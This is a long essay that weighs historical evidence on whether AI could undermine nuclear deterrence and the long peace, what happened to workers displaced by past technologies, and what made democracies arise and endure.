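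Pimpale (2026) thinks these analyses overlook cost. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, he argues that disarming strikes have been out of reach mainly because they were too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defences aren't worth building, but at $100,000 an interceptor they are. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, satellites that sweep the oceans and drones that trail submarines, while its rival still paid the old prices.

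A tenfold fall in price is plausible, since the price of an imaging satellite fell about fortyfold without modern AI. Pimpale argues that AI can repeat this because research and development made up 28 to 48% of spending at two rocket companies, and most of that paid for mental work. But cheaper hardware does not reduce the ocean noise that hides submarines, and the lagging country's decoys and netting are cheap too. His argument is more convincing for missile defence, though the starting price is very high. Winter-Levy cited a figure of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. The United States could easily afford that system at a tenth of the price, but it would still be exposed to Russia.

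### Fear of losing the second strike

Governments may react to the fear of a disarming strike before anyone can find the submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nuclear powers with this fear will move towards hair-trigger alert and take ambiguous warnings seriously. Pimpale expects them to rely more on launching at the first warning and to target their rivals' AI and chip industries. Horowitz (2026) suggests in the Texas National Security Review that states confident in their second strike are less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

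*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) links a nuclear scare in 1983 to VRYAN, a computer program the Soviet Union had built to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Soviet commanders put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise that year. But the paper also describes how AI could make a second strike more secure. More accurate warning systems would be less likely to miss a real attack, and automated retaliation could deter an enemy who hoped to kill the leadership first. The Soviet Dead Hand system served that purpose, but it required putting more trust in machines.

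### Democracy, trade and conquest

Democracies have almost never fought wars against one another. The political scientist Jack Levy wrote in 1988 that this absence was "as close as anything we have to an empirical law". This pattern helps explain why France and Germany, which fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, no longer prepare to fight each other. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa objected in 1995 that the pattern was hard to find before 1914 and that Cold War democracies had a common enemy.

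Shared democracy can't explain why the United States did not fight the Soviet Union, because the Soviet Union was never a democracy. Immanuel Kant thought that citizens who had to fight and pay for wars would be slow to consent to them. Autonomous weapons could weaken that restraint by putting fewer soldiers at risk. If AI helped to turn a democratic great power into a dictatorship, the restraint might disappear.

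Trade and investment give leaders something to lose if they go to war. In 2007 Erik Gartzke argued that open capital markets and economic development explained the peace that others had credited to democracy. Dafoe replied in 2011 that this result depended partly on leaving out some communist countries and the years before 1966. An older objection to the trade argument is that Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1914. Dale Copeland answers that trade restrains leaders only while they expect it to continue. Japan, which bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after Washington cut off the supply.

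The Cold War superpowers traded very little, and Gaddis thought their independence from each other had helped keep the peace. The United States and China trade heavily, but since 2022 Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. On Copeland's account, a government that expects to be shut out of the most valuable technology has less reason to avoid a war. Dependence on chips can also encourage restraint, because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced ones and a war over the island would probably cut off both countries' supply.

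Conquest may also be less profitable than it used to be. Jervis pointed out that an occupier needs a lot of cooperation from civilians to get much out of a modern society. Force can partly substitute for willing cooperation, as it did in occupied France. AI could reduce the need for either. A conqueror who captured automated factories, power stations and data centres would depend less on local people, if the defenders had not wrecked the equipment first.

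Governments have also come to treat seizing territory as illegitimate. In 2001 Mark Zacher calculated that about 80% of territorial wars before 1945 led to a transfer of territory, compared with about 30% afterwards. Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare but attempts to seize small areas had not, and that the states seizing small areas often hoped to avoid a war. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 fits that description, but in its 2022 invasion of Ukraine it attempted something much larger. AI has no obvious direct effect on the norm, though drones could make a quick seizure easier.

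William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the United States had become so strong that no other state would try to challenge it. This can't explain the peace before 1991, when the Soviet Union was roughly its military equal. Gaddis's balance between two superpowers ended in 1991, yet the peace continued. American strength also doesn't allow Washington to dictate to nuclear-armed rivals. Winter-Levy noted that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on issues that matter enough to it. AI could extend the American lead or give China one, and either change could be dangerous if it came quickly.

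### Why fast shifts in power cause wars

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out a bargaining model of war, which Robert Powell developed in 2006. The model starts from the puzzle of why states fight at all. War is costly, so two states that roughly agree on how a war would end should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them 10. Each therefore expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both than war, so one state's share can be anything between 40 and 60. The width of that range, 20, equals the combined cost of the war.

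Now suppose one state's odds will soon fall to 20%. Its rival will then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and will refuse to accept less, which leaves at most 30 for the declining state. The declining state can expect 40 if it fights now. The rival would promise it 40 permanently, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise once it was stronger. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

| Declining state's odds after the shift | Most it can get later | What it expects from fighting now | Result |
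|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55 | 40 | Peace can hold |
| 30% | 40 | 40 | Borderline |
| 20% | 30 | 40 | No division keeps the peace |

Peace breaks down when the shift is larger than the two states' combined losses from war, which are 20 here. A fall from 50% to 20% is a shift of 30, while a fall to 45% is a shift of only 5. The states could still avoid the war in the last row if the rising one handed the other something worth at least 10 that it could not take back later. A country ahead in AI might do this by sharing the technology or accepting limits that others could verify, though it would be hard to make either irreversible.

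The speed of decline matters because a state that declines over twenty years can keep much of its old share in the meantime, and may prefer that to a war now. Some German generals wanted war in 1914 because they expected Russia to complete a rearmament programme by 1917. If AI capabilities keep doubling every few months, a military balance that depended on them could shift even faster.

The model also shows how nuclear deterrence can keep a shift in power from causing a war. If a war would cost each side 60, the joint cost is 120, which is more than the largest possible change in the odds, 100. This fits the American decision not to attack the Soviet Union around 1950, when Bradley thought the cost of a war would be enormous. AI could undo this protection if it gave one country both better odds and a way to escape retaliation. A rival would see that coming and might try to stop it, though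 an open attack would be suicidal as long as the leader's arsenal could survive. Sabotaging the leader's data centres would look safer, but could start the war that both sides wanted to avoid. Jervis noted that it can be rational to start a war one expects to lose if not fighting seems even worse.

### Which causes AI is likely to change

American primacy looks the most exposed to AI, because it is a lead that a fast-moving technology could widen or reverse. The contest over chips could disrupt trade, and automation could raise the low return on conquest. The peace between democracies is secure only as long as AI leaves the democracies intact. The norm against taking territory looks less exposed, and so, at least until the 2040s, does submarine deterrence. Other parts of deterrence, namely mobile missiles and the judgement of leaders who fear a disarming strike, are more vulnerable.

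Peace between democracies does not cover the United States and China, and American primacy offers less protection against China as China grows stronger. That leaves the planner mainly with deterrence and trade, plus whatever restraint comes from the norm against conquest and its poor returns. Of these, only deterrence also restrained the Soviet Union, and AI seems unlikely to remove it soon. The planner can therefore still rely on the long peace when planning for the 2030s, but should spend money on keeping submarines hidden and giving leaders time to decide.

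## Historical evidence on how displaced workers found new work

Planners have better evidence about causes when they study jobs than when they study war, because historians can follow particular workers after a machine took over their work. Long before anyone collected employment statistics, economists were arguing about why such workers found other jobs.

### Ricardo and Keynes

The British economist David Ricardo long believed that machines benefited every class. He reasoned that if a machine let stocking makers quadruple their output while people bought only twice as many stockings, some makers would lose their jobs. But the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owners would use it to hire people to make something else. In 1821 he retracted this view in a new chapter of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*.

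In Ricardo's example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, leaving £2,000 in profit. One year he has half of them build a machine instead, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for wages, enough to employ only about 42% as many people as before. He loses nothing, because the machine keeps his profit at £2,000. Ricardo concluded that workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error".

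Ricardo expected the harm to workers from machinery to pass, because cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and spend part of the savings on wages. His example assumed that a machine was introduced suddenly, to make the principle clear, but he thought that real inventions spread gradually. He opposed discouraging machinery because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home, whereas a machine in Britain "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". British wages continued to lag for about two decades after his death in 1823, then rose strongly.

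As the Depression was setting in, John Maynard Keynes wrote in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that technical efficiency was growing faster than "we can deal with the problem of labour absorption". He called the result technological unemployment and thought it was temporary. He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, and that people might share out the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks.

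Unemployment got much worse before it got better, passing 20% of insured workers in Britain in the early 1930s, but most economists blame a collapse in spending for that, not machines. After the Second World War, Britain had more than two decades of nearly full employment. Incomes in Britain and the United States are already within the range Keynes predicted, but he was wrong about hours. The fifteen-hour week he expected comes to under 800 hours a year, less than half of what a full-time American works. Keynes thought people would satisfy their basic needs and then choose leisure, but they bought more goods and services instead, and supplying these gave other people jobs.

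### The Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels described in 1845 how English factory owners grew rich while their workers did not. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compared the growth of output per worker with the growth of real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living).

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
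| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

The average real wage did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work at fifteen in 1800 could have reached middle age without seeing a general rise in wages. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by the middle of the nineteenth, and recovered by 1900.

Allen explains both phases with one model. The new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so the profit rate doubled. Owners invested part of their profits, and once there was enough capital to use the technology fully, wages grew along with output. Ricardo had expected a similar recovery, in which profits eventually pay for more jobs.

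Other historians doubt that the pause was so severe. Allen's 12% comes from wage data compiled by Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark, and separately Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, have built more optimistic wage series. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) compares the estimates and puts the growth of output per worker at 38%, not 46%.

| Wage series | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 |
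|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, with his own cost-of-living index | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figures show no pause. Allen found them unconvincing, and Crafts also saw no good reason to prefer the optimistic series. But Crafts disagreed with Allen about labour's share. Calculating that share requires adjusting wages for the prices of what the country produces, not what workers buy. The two differed because workers spent much of their pay on food, while Britain's factories made cloth that was rapidly getting cheaper. Crafts made this adjustment and found that labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, while Allen has it falling to 44%. On Crafts's figures, the owners of capital gained mainly at the expense of landlords.

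Crafts found that workers' buying power rose only 14% between 1770 and 1830, while output per worker rose 25%. He considered this respectable, because the population was growing so fast that earlier experience would have predicted a fall in wages. He also stressed how slowly the technology spread. Steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and had its greatest effect almost a century after James Watt's patent. Britain's industrial revolution is therefore poor evidence for either alarm or reassurance about a technology that spreads quickly.

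Averages also hide what happened to handloom weavers. Their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, because spinning machines had made yarn plentiful, then fell to 43,000 by 1850 as power looms spread. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, then fell back to 75 by 1830. Over roughly the same decades, the share of British families in lower-middle-class occupations grew from 8.6% to 15.4%, but these figures don't show that displaced weavers got those better jobs.

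### The telephone operators

Finding out who gets the new jobs requires following the same people for years. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) does this for American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920, about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators, and their main employer, AT&T, was the largest in the country. AT&T then began installing dial telephones and mechanical switches one city at a time.

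Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's change from manual to mechanical telephone switching. Using complete census records, they compared 261 smaller cities that had changed by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not. After a city changed, its number of young operators fell by 50 to 80%. About 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women disappeared almost immediately.

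The women who lost their jobs were hard to track because most changed their names when they married. The researchers followed about 27,000 telephone operators for ten years using family trees that descendants had posted on a genealogy website, and compared each operator with similar working women from her own neighbourhood. Operators in cities that switched to mechanical exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

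Women who reached working age after the change did much better. The share of them in work stayed about the same, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. Among those with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in typing and secretarial work rose by 0.5 and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Teenagers mostly went into restaurants and similar service jobs, and women in their early twenties more often found office work at similar pay.

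Feigenbaum and Gross also looked for the source of the new jobs. Cheaper telephone service can't explain them, because companies generally raised their charges after the switch. They detected no fall in wages, although their data could have missed a change of up to 10%. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who wanted someone to take notes, for example, no longer had to compete with the telephone company for staff. But employment fell after the switch in cities where the Depression began most severely, and manufacturing cities also absorbed fewer young women.

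The researchers concluded that local economies can adjust to large shocks fairly quickly, and they expected most automation today to happen more slowly, giving people more time. That expectation is less secure for AI, because its abilities have been growing far faster than the dial telephone spread. Their method also compares cities with one another, so it can't show what would have happened if every city had switched in the same year and several other common occupations had disappeared along with the operators.

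### New work since 1940

The secretaries in doctors' offices were a small example of new work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measured it across the American economy. The Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles to classify what people write on their forms, and adds new titles over time. The team compared editions from 1940 to 2018 and counted a title as new work when it first appeared. David Autor, the economist who led the study, told MIT News that about six in ten of today's jobs did not exist in 1940.

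The index is slow to record new jobs. The Wright brothers described themselves as aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" became a recognised category only in 1950. A new title may also describe an old task. The public census data do not identify who holds each new job, so six in ten is an estimate. MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* reports on a follow-up by the same team, which used confidential records of individual workers and found that about 18% of workers in 2011–2023 were in lines of work introduced since 1970. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't directly conflict, but the gap suggests that the share of new work depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

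To find where new work came from, the team compared the wording of patents with descriptions of jobs. They classed a patent as automating if it resembled the tasks workers performed. They classed it as augmenting if it resembled the goods or services an occupation produced, because it might make that output better or more varied. Only the augmenting patents led to new job titles. New titles also appeared faster in occupations where demand grew for other reasons, such as an ageing population, and more slowly where Chinese imports cut demand.

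Two findings by Autor and colleagues count against the simple view that new work absorbs displaced workers. Before 1980, most new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs, but since then it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. Automation has also reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than in the previous forty years, while the effect of augmentation has not grown to match. Autor and colleagues say only tentatively that automation may be outpacing augmentation.

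New work also goes disproportionately to people under 30, which fits what happened after the switch to dial telephones. It pays more than similar older work at first, but the premium fades as more people learn the skills, according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*. Workers who arrive early therefore gain the most, and displaced workers in their fifties are seldom among them.

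### Why cheaper cloth first created jobs

Automation can also increase employment in the industry being automated. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, found that employment in American cotton textiles, steel and cars rose for decades while machines made workers more productive, then fell for decades as productivity kept rising. During the nineteenth century, machines removed about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew.

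Bessen's explanation rests on demand. The number of jobs in an industry is the quantity it sells divided by the output of each worker. Suppose that output per worker rises fourfold and the price falls to a quarter. What happens to jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly sales respond to a lower price:

jobs after ÷ jobs before = 4^(e − 1)

| Elasticity (e) | Sales | Jobs |
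|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Grow eightfold | Double |
| 1 | Grow fourfold | Stay the same |
| 0.5 | Double | Halve |

The last row shows Ricardo's stocking trade. Bessen argued that industries tend to move down this table as they mature. In the early nineteenth century, cloth was so expensive that most people owned few clothes, and each fall in price let them buy many more. By the middle of the twentieth century they had full wardrobes, so they bought little more cloth when prices fell further. A family likewise gains more from its first car than from its third.

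This account covers only three industries, and imports also took many American textile and steel jobs in later decades. It suggests that total employment held up partly because new industries were adding jobs while old ones were losing them. AI could make legal advice or software much cheaper, and people may want far more of both. But the formula assumes that each unit still takes some human labour. If it takes none, higher sales create no jobs. Full automation has been rare so far. Bessen found that, of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, automation had eliminated only the lift operator by 2010.

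### The horse

Horses are the best-known example of displaced workers who did not find new work, though machines at first increased demand for them. Railways replaced horses on long journeys but needed horse-drawn carts at every station, and the number of horses and mules on American farms rose from about 4 million in 1840 to more than 20 million in 1900. It peaked at about 26 million during the First World War and had fallen to about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries could by then do nearly all the work horses had done. Someone relying on the record up to 1900 would have expected engines to keep creating work for horses.

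Clark argued in 2007 that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that this wage had fallen below the cost of its feed. Comparative advantage, which economists often cite to reassure workers, implies that people can earn something by specialising in what machines do relatively least well, but not that they will earn enough to live on. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), the Oxford economist Nassau Senior accepted that a machine could lower wages if it consumed more of the goods that labourers live on than it produced. Data centres that compete with households for electricity and land raise a similar concern.

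Horses were used mainly for their muscle, while a displaced operator could type, serve food or learn bookkeeping. Unlike horses, whose numbers fell partly because owners stopped breeding them, people can also own shares in the machines and vote to tax the machines' owners. But a varied set of skills protects workers only while machines lack some of them, and many workers own little besides their ability to work. The decline of horses shows that displaced labor can stop finding new work after a century of doing so. It is weak evidence that the same will happen to people, because nobody has yet built a machine that does nearly everything a person is paid for.

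### What absorption has depended on

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a Cato Institute commentary, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" to AI and draws a reassuring conclusion from it. Whether that conclusion holds depends on four circumstances that accompanied earlier recoveries.

People kept an advantage in some valuable tasks. The dial telephone exchange could connect a call but could not take a doctor's notes. AI threatens this advantage more than earlier machines did because the same system can write, program and answer customers, so a worker who moves to a neighbouring office job may face competition from it again. If AI also learns new tasks as quickly as employers invent them, new work would no longer restore the demand for labour. Economists have studied this case in formal models.

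Growing demand helped displaced workers find new work, and it is the condition that governments can do most about. In the cities worst hit by the Depression, young women had the same skills as those elsewhere, but local employers lacked customers. AI might raise demand by making goods cheaper, or weaken it if the income it generates goes mostly to people who save it.

**Change was slow enough for a generation to adjust.** If careers last about forty years and nobody new enters an occupation, it shrinks by roughly 2.5% a year through retirement alone. A faster decline forces people out in mid-career. The number of American farm workers fell by an average of about 1.4% a year over the twentieth century, though faster after 1940, so much of the adjustment could happen as farmers' children chose other jobs. By contrast, the number of handloom weavers fell by about 5.6% a year between 1820 and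 1850. A planner can compute this rate for any occupation that AI affects, and would see signs of displacement in it earlier than in the unemployment rate.

**Owners could not replace labour altogether.** Even after the switch, AT&T needed operators for long-distance calls and technicians for the equipment. Workers whom an employer still needs can bargain for part of the gains. In April 1919, telephone operators across New England struck for six days and won a pay rise. Higher pay also made machines more attractive, since, as Ricardo observed, employers often can't use machinery profitably until wages rise. For two centuries, workers still had a strong position somewhere else in the economy, because employers needed people to build, run and sell the new machines.

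## Historical evidence on why democracy spread and lasted

Workers kept bargaining power through two centuries of mechanisation, and that power may also have helped them get the vote, as Dafoe assumes in his argument about the state's need for its citizens.

The reasons a country became democratic may differ from the reasons it stayed democratic. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, at the end of a war for which it had conscripted millions of them. It ended conscription in 1960, and men kept the vote. A planner in a rich democracy mainly needs to know what keeps democracy going, but most historians and political scientists have studied how it began.

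### Rising incomes

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset argued that richer countries are more likely to sustain democracy, partly because wealth brings schools, cities and a large middle class. Przeworski's survival figures partly support this, but he and his colleagues found no evidence that wealth turned dictatorships into democracies.

Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and their colleagues doubted that wealth makes countries become democratic or stay democratic. Rich countries are more democratic than poor ones, but something in their past might have made them both rich and democratic. They therefore compared each country with itself over time. Their statistical model gave every country a fixed effect, a term that accounts for anything about the country that never changes, such as its geography or colonial history. In data mostly from 1950 to 2000, the effect of income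 then fell to about zero. They concluded that some countries had started on a path to both wealth and democracy about five hundred years ago. If they are right, becoming much richer through AI will not make a country's democracy any safer.

*Economic Development and Democracy* (Treisman 2020) reviewed the replies. Researchers who extended the data back to the mid-nineteenth century found that income or primary schooling did predict both the arrival and the survival of democracy. Treisman kept the fixed effects but varied the time between observations, and estimated how much more likely a dictatorship was to introduce competitive elections if its income per person was ten times as high.

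| Time between observations | Increase in the chance of competitive elections |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 percentage points |
| 5 years | 10 points |
| 10 years | 37 points |
| 20 years | 69 points |

Twenty years at 1.5 points each would add up to only about 30 points, so the one-year figures don't capture the whole effect. Treisman thinks that wealth makes a dictatorship ready for democracy, but that the change usually comes only when the country gets a new leader, which may take many years. He estimated that an existing democracy's chance of lasting another twenty years rose from about zero at $2,000 per person to near certainty at $10,000. The direction of this effect is more believable than its size, because the estimate rests on 123 observations and the same model implies that a tenfold rise in income adds more than 100 points to the chance of survival, which is impossible.

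Income may also stand in for schooling and factory jobs, which may protect democracy where money alone does not. According to Treisman, the only countries that have ever passed an income of about $25,000 per person are developed democracies, a few dictatorships with enormous oil revenues, and Singapore. The oil states got rich without much industry, and their citizens have less schooling than those of other countries with similar incomes.

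### The workers that industry needed

In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) explains democracy by the kind of worker that each generation of machines required. The first factories replaced craftsmen with unskilled workers. In American manufacturing, the share of skilled workers fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Wages were low, profits were high, and property owners feared that poor voters would take their wealth. In the twentieth century, electricity and the assembly line created demand for people who could read instructions and repair machines. Pay rose and incomes became more equal, so the rich had less to fear from elections.

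To test this, Boix used data on countries from 1900 to 2017, with fixed effects for country and year. Democracy was associated with higher income and lower inequality, and inequality mattered less in richer countries. But he used a statistical model to estimate many missing inequality figures, and his measure includes the share of workers in farming, so it may partly reflect how industrial a country was.

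The timing also fits democracy's survival better than its beginnings. The richest tenth in England and Wales still received just under half of all income in 1914, four years before nearly all men got the vote, and their share fell below 30% only in the late 1960s. France and Switzerland gave all men the vote in 1848, when factory owners still wanted unskilled workers. Boix's account of the early factories relies on a fall in labour's share of British income that Crafts disputes.

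Many democracies failed between the wars, but Western Europe's democracies lasted after 1945. Boix observes that the industrial structure of most European countries in the late 1940s was similar to that of the 1920s. He attributes the survival of these democracies to a bargain in which workers moderated their demands and owners accepted elections and welfare spending. If he is right, technology made the bargain possible, but politicians and unions still had to reach it.

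Computers have since reversed some of the conditions that Boix thinks helped democracy. The share of working-age Americans in routine jobs fell from about 45% in the mid-1980s to 31% in 2014. Mainstream parties in Western Europe won the votes of 70% of the electorate until 1970, but only 45% by 2010. Yet Boix finds little evidence that developed countries have stopped being democracies, which he attributes to their wealth. A tax rise hurts a rich person less in a rich country, so losing an election is easier to accept.

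Democracies have survived a fall in demand for middle-skilled workers, which is useful evidence for AI planners. It doesn't show whether they would survive a fall in demand for nearly all workers. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) expected the greatest danger in poorer industrial countries. Robots could make it pointless for companies to manufacture there, while voters in rich democracies could press their governments to respond.

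#### Schools

Employers who need educated workers have a reason to support public schools, and educated workers are harder to ignore politically. But a factory owner who pays for schools waits years for a return and shares it with other employers, so this motive may have been weak. Governments also had other reasons to teach people to read. Prussia built one of Europe's first mass school systems and remained undemocratic until 1918. In 2021 the political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that states had usually expanded primary schooling well before they became democratic.

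That order of events is consistent with schooling as a cause of democracy. It also shows that rulers could want educated subjects for a long time without giving them power. Singapore, whose workers are among the best educated in the world, still has only a limited democracy.

### Mass armies

Before railways, an army lived largely off the land it marched through, so an army of millions would have starved. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested the effect of railways on army size using wartime records of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. After 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform was about two percentage points higher. That share fell by about the same amount after 1970, around the time that cruise missiles made it possible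 to hit distant targets accurately.

Onorato and colleagues found no similar jump after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms. Their results depend partly on the two world wars, and there have been few great-power wars since 1970 for comparison. The evidence for railways is stronger than the evidence for missiles, because governments that expected war did not build more track.

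Political scientists have long suspected that mass armies helped to spread the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008), in *War and Endogenous Democracy*, set out a mechanism. Conscripts fight badly unless they expect to gain from victory. Rulers can promise them pensions or land, but may break the promise once peace comes and they no longer need the soldiers. Giving soldiers the vote makes the promise believable, because they can then enforce it themselves. The same commitment problem can cause wars between states.

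The timing of universal suffrage in Europe is weaker evidence than it looks that states extended the vote to reward men for fighting. Ticchi and Vindigni date universal suffrage to 1915 in Denmark and Norway, 1918 in Austria and Sweden, 1919 in Germany and the Netherlands, and 1946 in France and Italy. But Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands were neutral in the First World War, so although they kept troops ready, they did not need to reward men for fighting. Swedish conservatives gave way in November 1918, after the German monarchy fell, partly because they feared a revolution at home.

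Other countries raised huge armies without becoming democracies. Austria-Hungary adopted universal conscription in 1868, Japan in 1873 and Russia in 1874, and none was a democracy in 1914. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that rulers who expect another war soon have reason to keep their promises to soldiers, so they need not offer the vote. They use this to explain why Germany built a welfare state instead of becoming a democracy. A working paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argues that rulers also motivated soldiers by offering public services and trying to create a shared national identity.

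*Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) proposes a different motive for the rich to extend the vote. Poorer citizens pay less of the tax that buys weapons, so a parliament they help elect will spend more on arms, which can deter enemies. The paper supports this argument with case studies of Britain, France and the United States.

Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war mobilised a share of their population about 1.3 percentage points larger than other great powers did. Voters may be more willing to fight, or governments that needed many soldiers may have been quicker to extend the vote, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

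Mass armies are the clearest case of a supposed cause of democracy disappearing while democracy survived. By the 1970s, great powers were again mobilising only small shares of their people, and the United States ended its draft in 1973. According to Boix, the share of countries that were democracies rose from between 30 and 40% in the mid-twentieth century to about 60% in the early 2000s. But governments in those decades still needed people as workers and taxpayers. They also needed soldiers willing to obey, which autonomous weapons could change.

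### Landlords and farm machines

Landowners often had the most to lose from democracy, because they could not move their land abroad to escape taxes and many depended on cheap labour that voters might free. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (1966), the sociologist Barrington Moore argued that differences in landlords' need to control labour helped send countries down different political paths. English landlords turned to commercial farming and pushed many peasants off the land, so they had less need to control them by force. Prussian landlords kept their workers under tight control and allied with the state against democracy.

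The American South is a more recent example. From the 1890s, southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to stop most Black citizens from voting, which suited planters who wanted a cheap and dependent workforce. Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argued in 1999 that mechanisation gave planters less reason to keep their workers dependent, so southern politicians eased their opposition to federal welfare programmes. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, while this change was under way.

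Mechanisation was only one influence on the Act. The civil rights movement forced Congress to respond, and millions of Black southerners had already moved to northern cities where they could vote, many because employers there wanted workers. The case is still an important exception to the argument that citizens have power only when elites need their labour, because planters' need for Black workers gave them a reason to keep those workers from voting. AI that replaces workers could similarly weaken employers' interest in controlling them. But cotton pickers could leave for other jobs, which workers might not be able to do if AI did most kinds of work.

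### Oil states

Some governments already get most of their money from selling oil, which a small and partly foreign workforce can extract, so they need little work from their citizens. Scholars call them rentier states because they rely on resource income instead of taxes. A ruler who doesn't need taxes has less reason to bargain with the people who would pay them.

Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, looked at 114 countries that were dictatorships in 1960 or when they later became independent. None with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become a democracy since 1960. Ross had helped start this debate with a 2001 article, so he was not a neutral judge, but he cites another researcher's review of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil reduced democracy. He acknowledges that scholars still disagree about why, though low taxes, government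 jobs and well-funded security forces could all contribute.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the finding. They argued that oil-dependent countries differ from others in ways that could explain their politics. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time and found no sign that relying on natural resources fuels authoritarianism. Most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined had become more democratic.

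Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied with the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They pointed out that no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, so most of the record since 1800 provides no evidence about oil's effects. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the gap was fivefold.

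Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms, just as prices rose. Rulers could then pay for their states by selling oil. Andersen and Ross conclude that a cause of democracy can be weak in one era and strong in the next, so researchers can reach the wrong conclusion by averaging its effect over two centuries.

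Researchers still dispute whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and freedom. The relationship also varies by region. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning showed that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it.

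Oil states are a limited preview of how AI might affect rich democracies. Ross reports that the best-supported effect of oil is to help dictatorships last. Evidence that it destroys democracies is weaker. Norway was a rich democracy when it found oil in 1969 and is still one. Venezuela was poorer and more dependent on oil, and its elected presidents dismantled its democracy after 1999. Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, so even its history doesn't show what happens when a rich democracy stops needing them.

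The history of oil revenue raises the question of who will collect the income from AI. If private companies keep most of it, the government will still need to tax someone. If the state owns the companies, or can meet its costs by taxing a handful of them, its finances will look more like those of an oil state after 1980. The comparison is loose, since the oil companies of the 1950s were mostly foreign, and domestic AI companies could gain political power.

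### American power and democratic ideas

Democracy may have spread mainly because democracies won the big wars. More than half of the democracies that existed after the First World War had failed by 1940. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, quoted on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, argued that without American power there would probably have been no democracies left by the end of the twentieth century. Hanson expected that if the American continents had not existed, traditional empires would have won the world wars and would run most of the world today.

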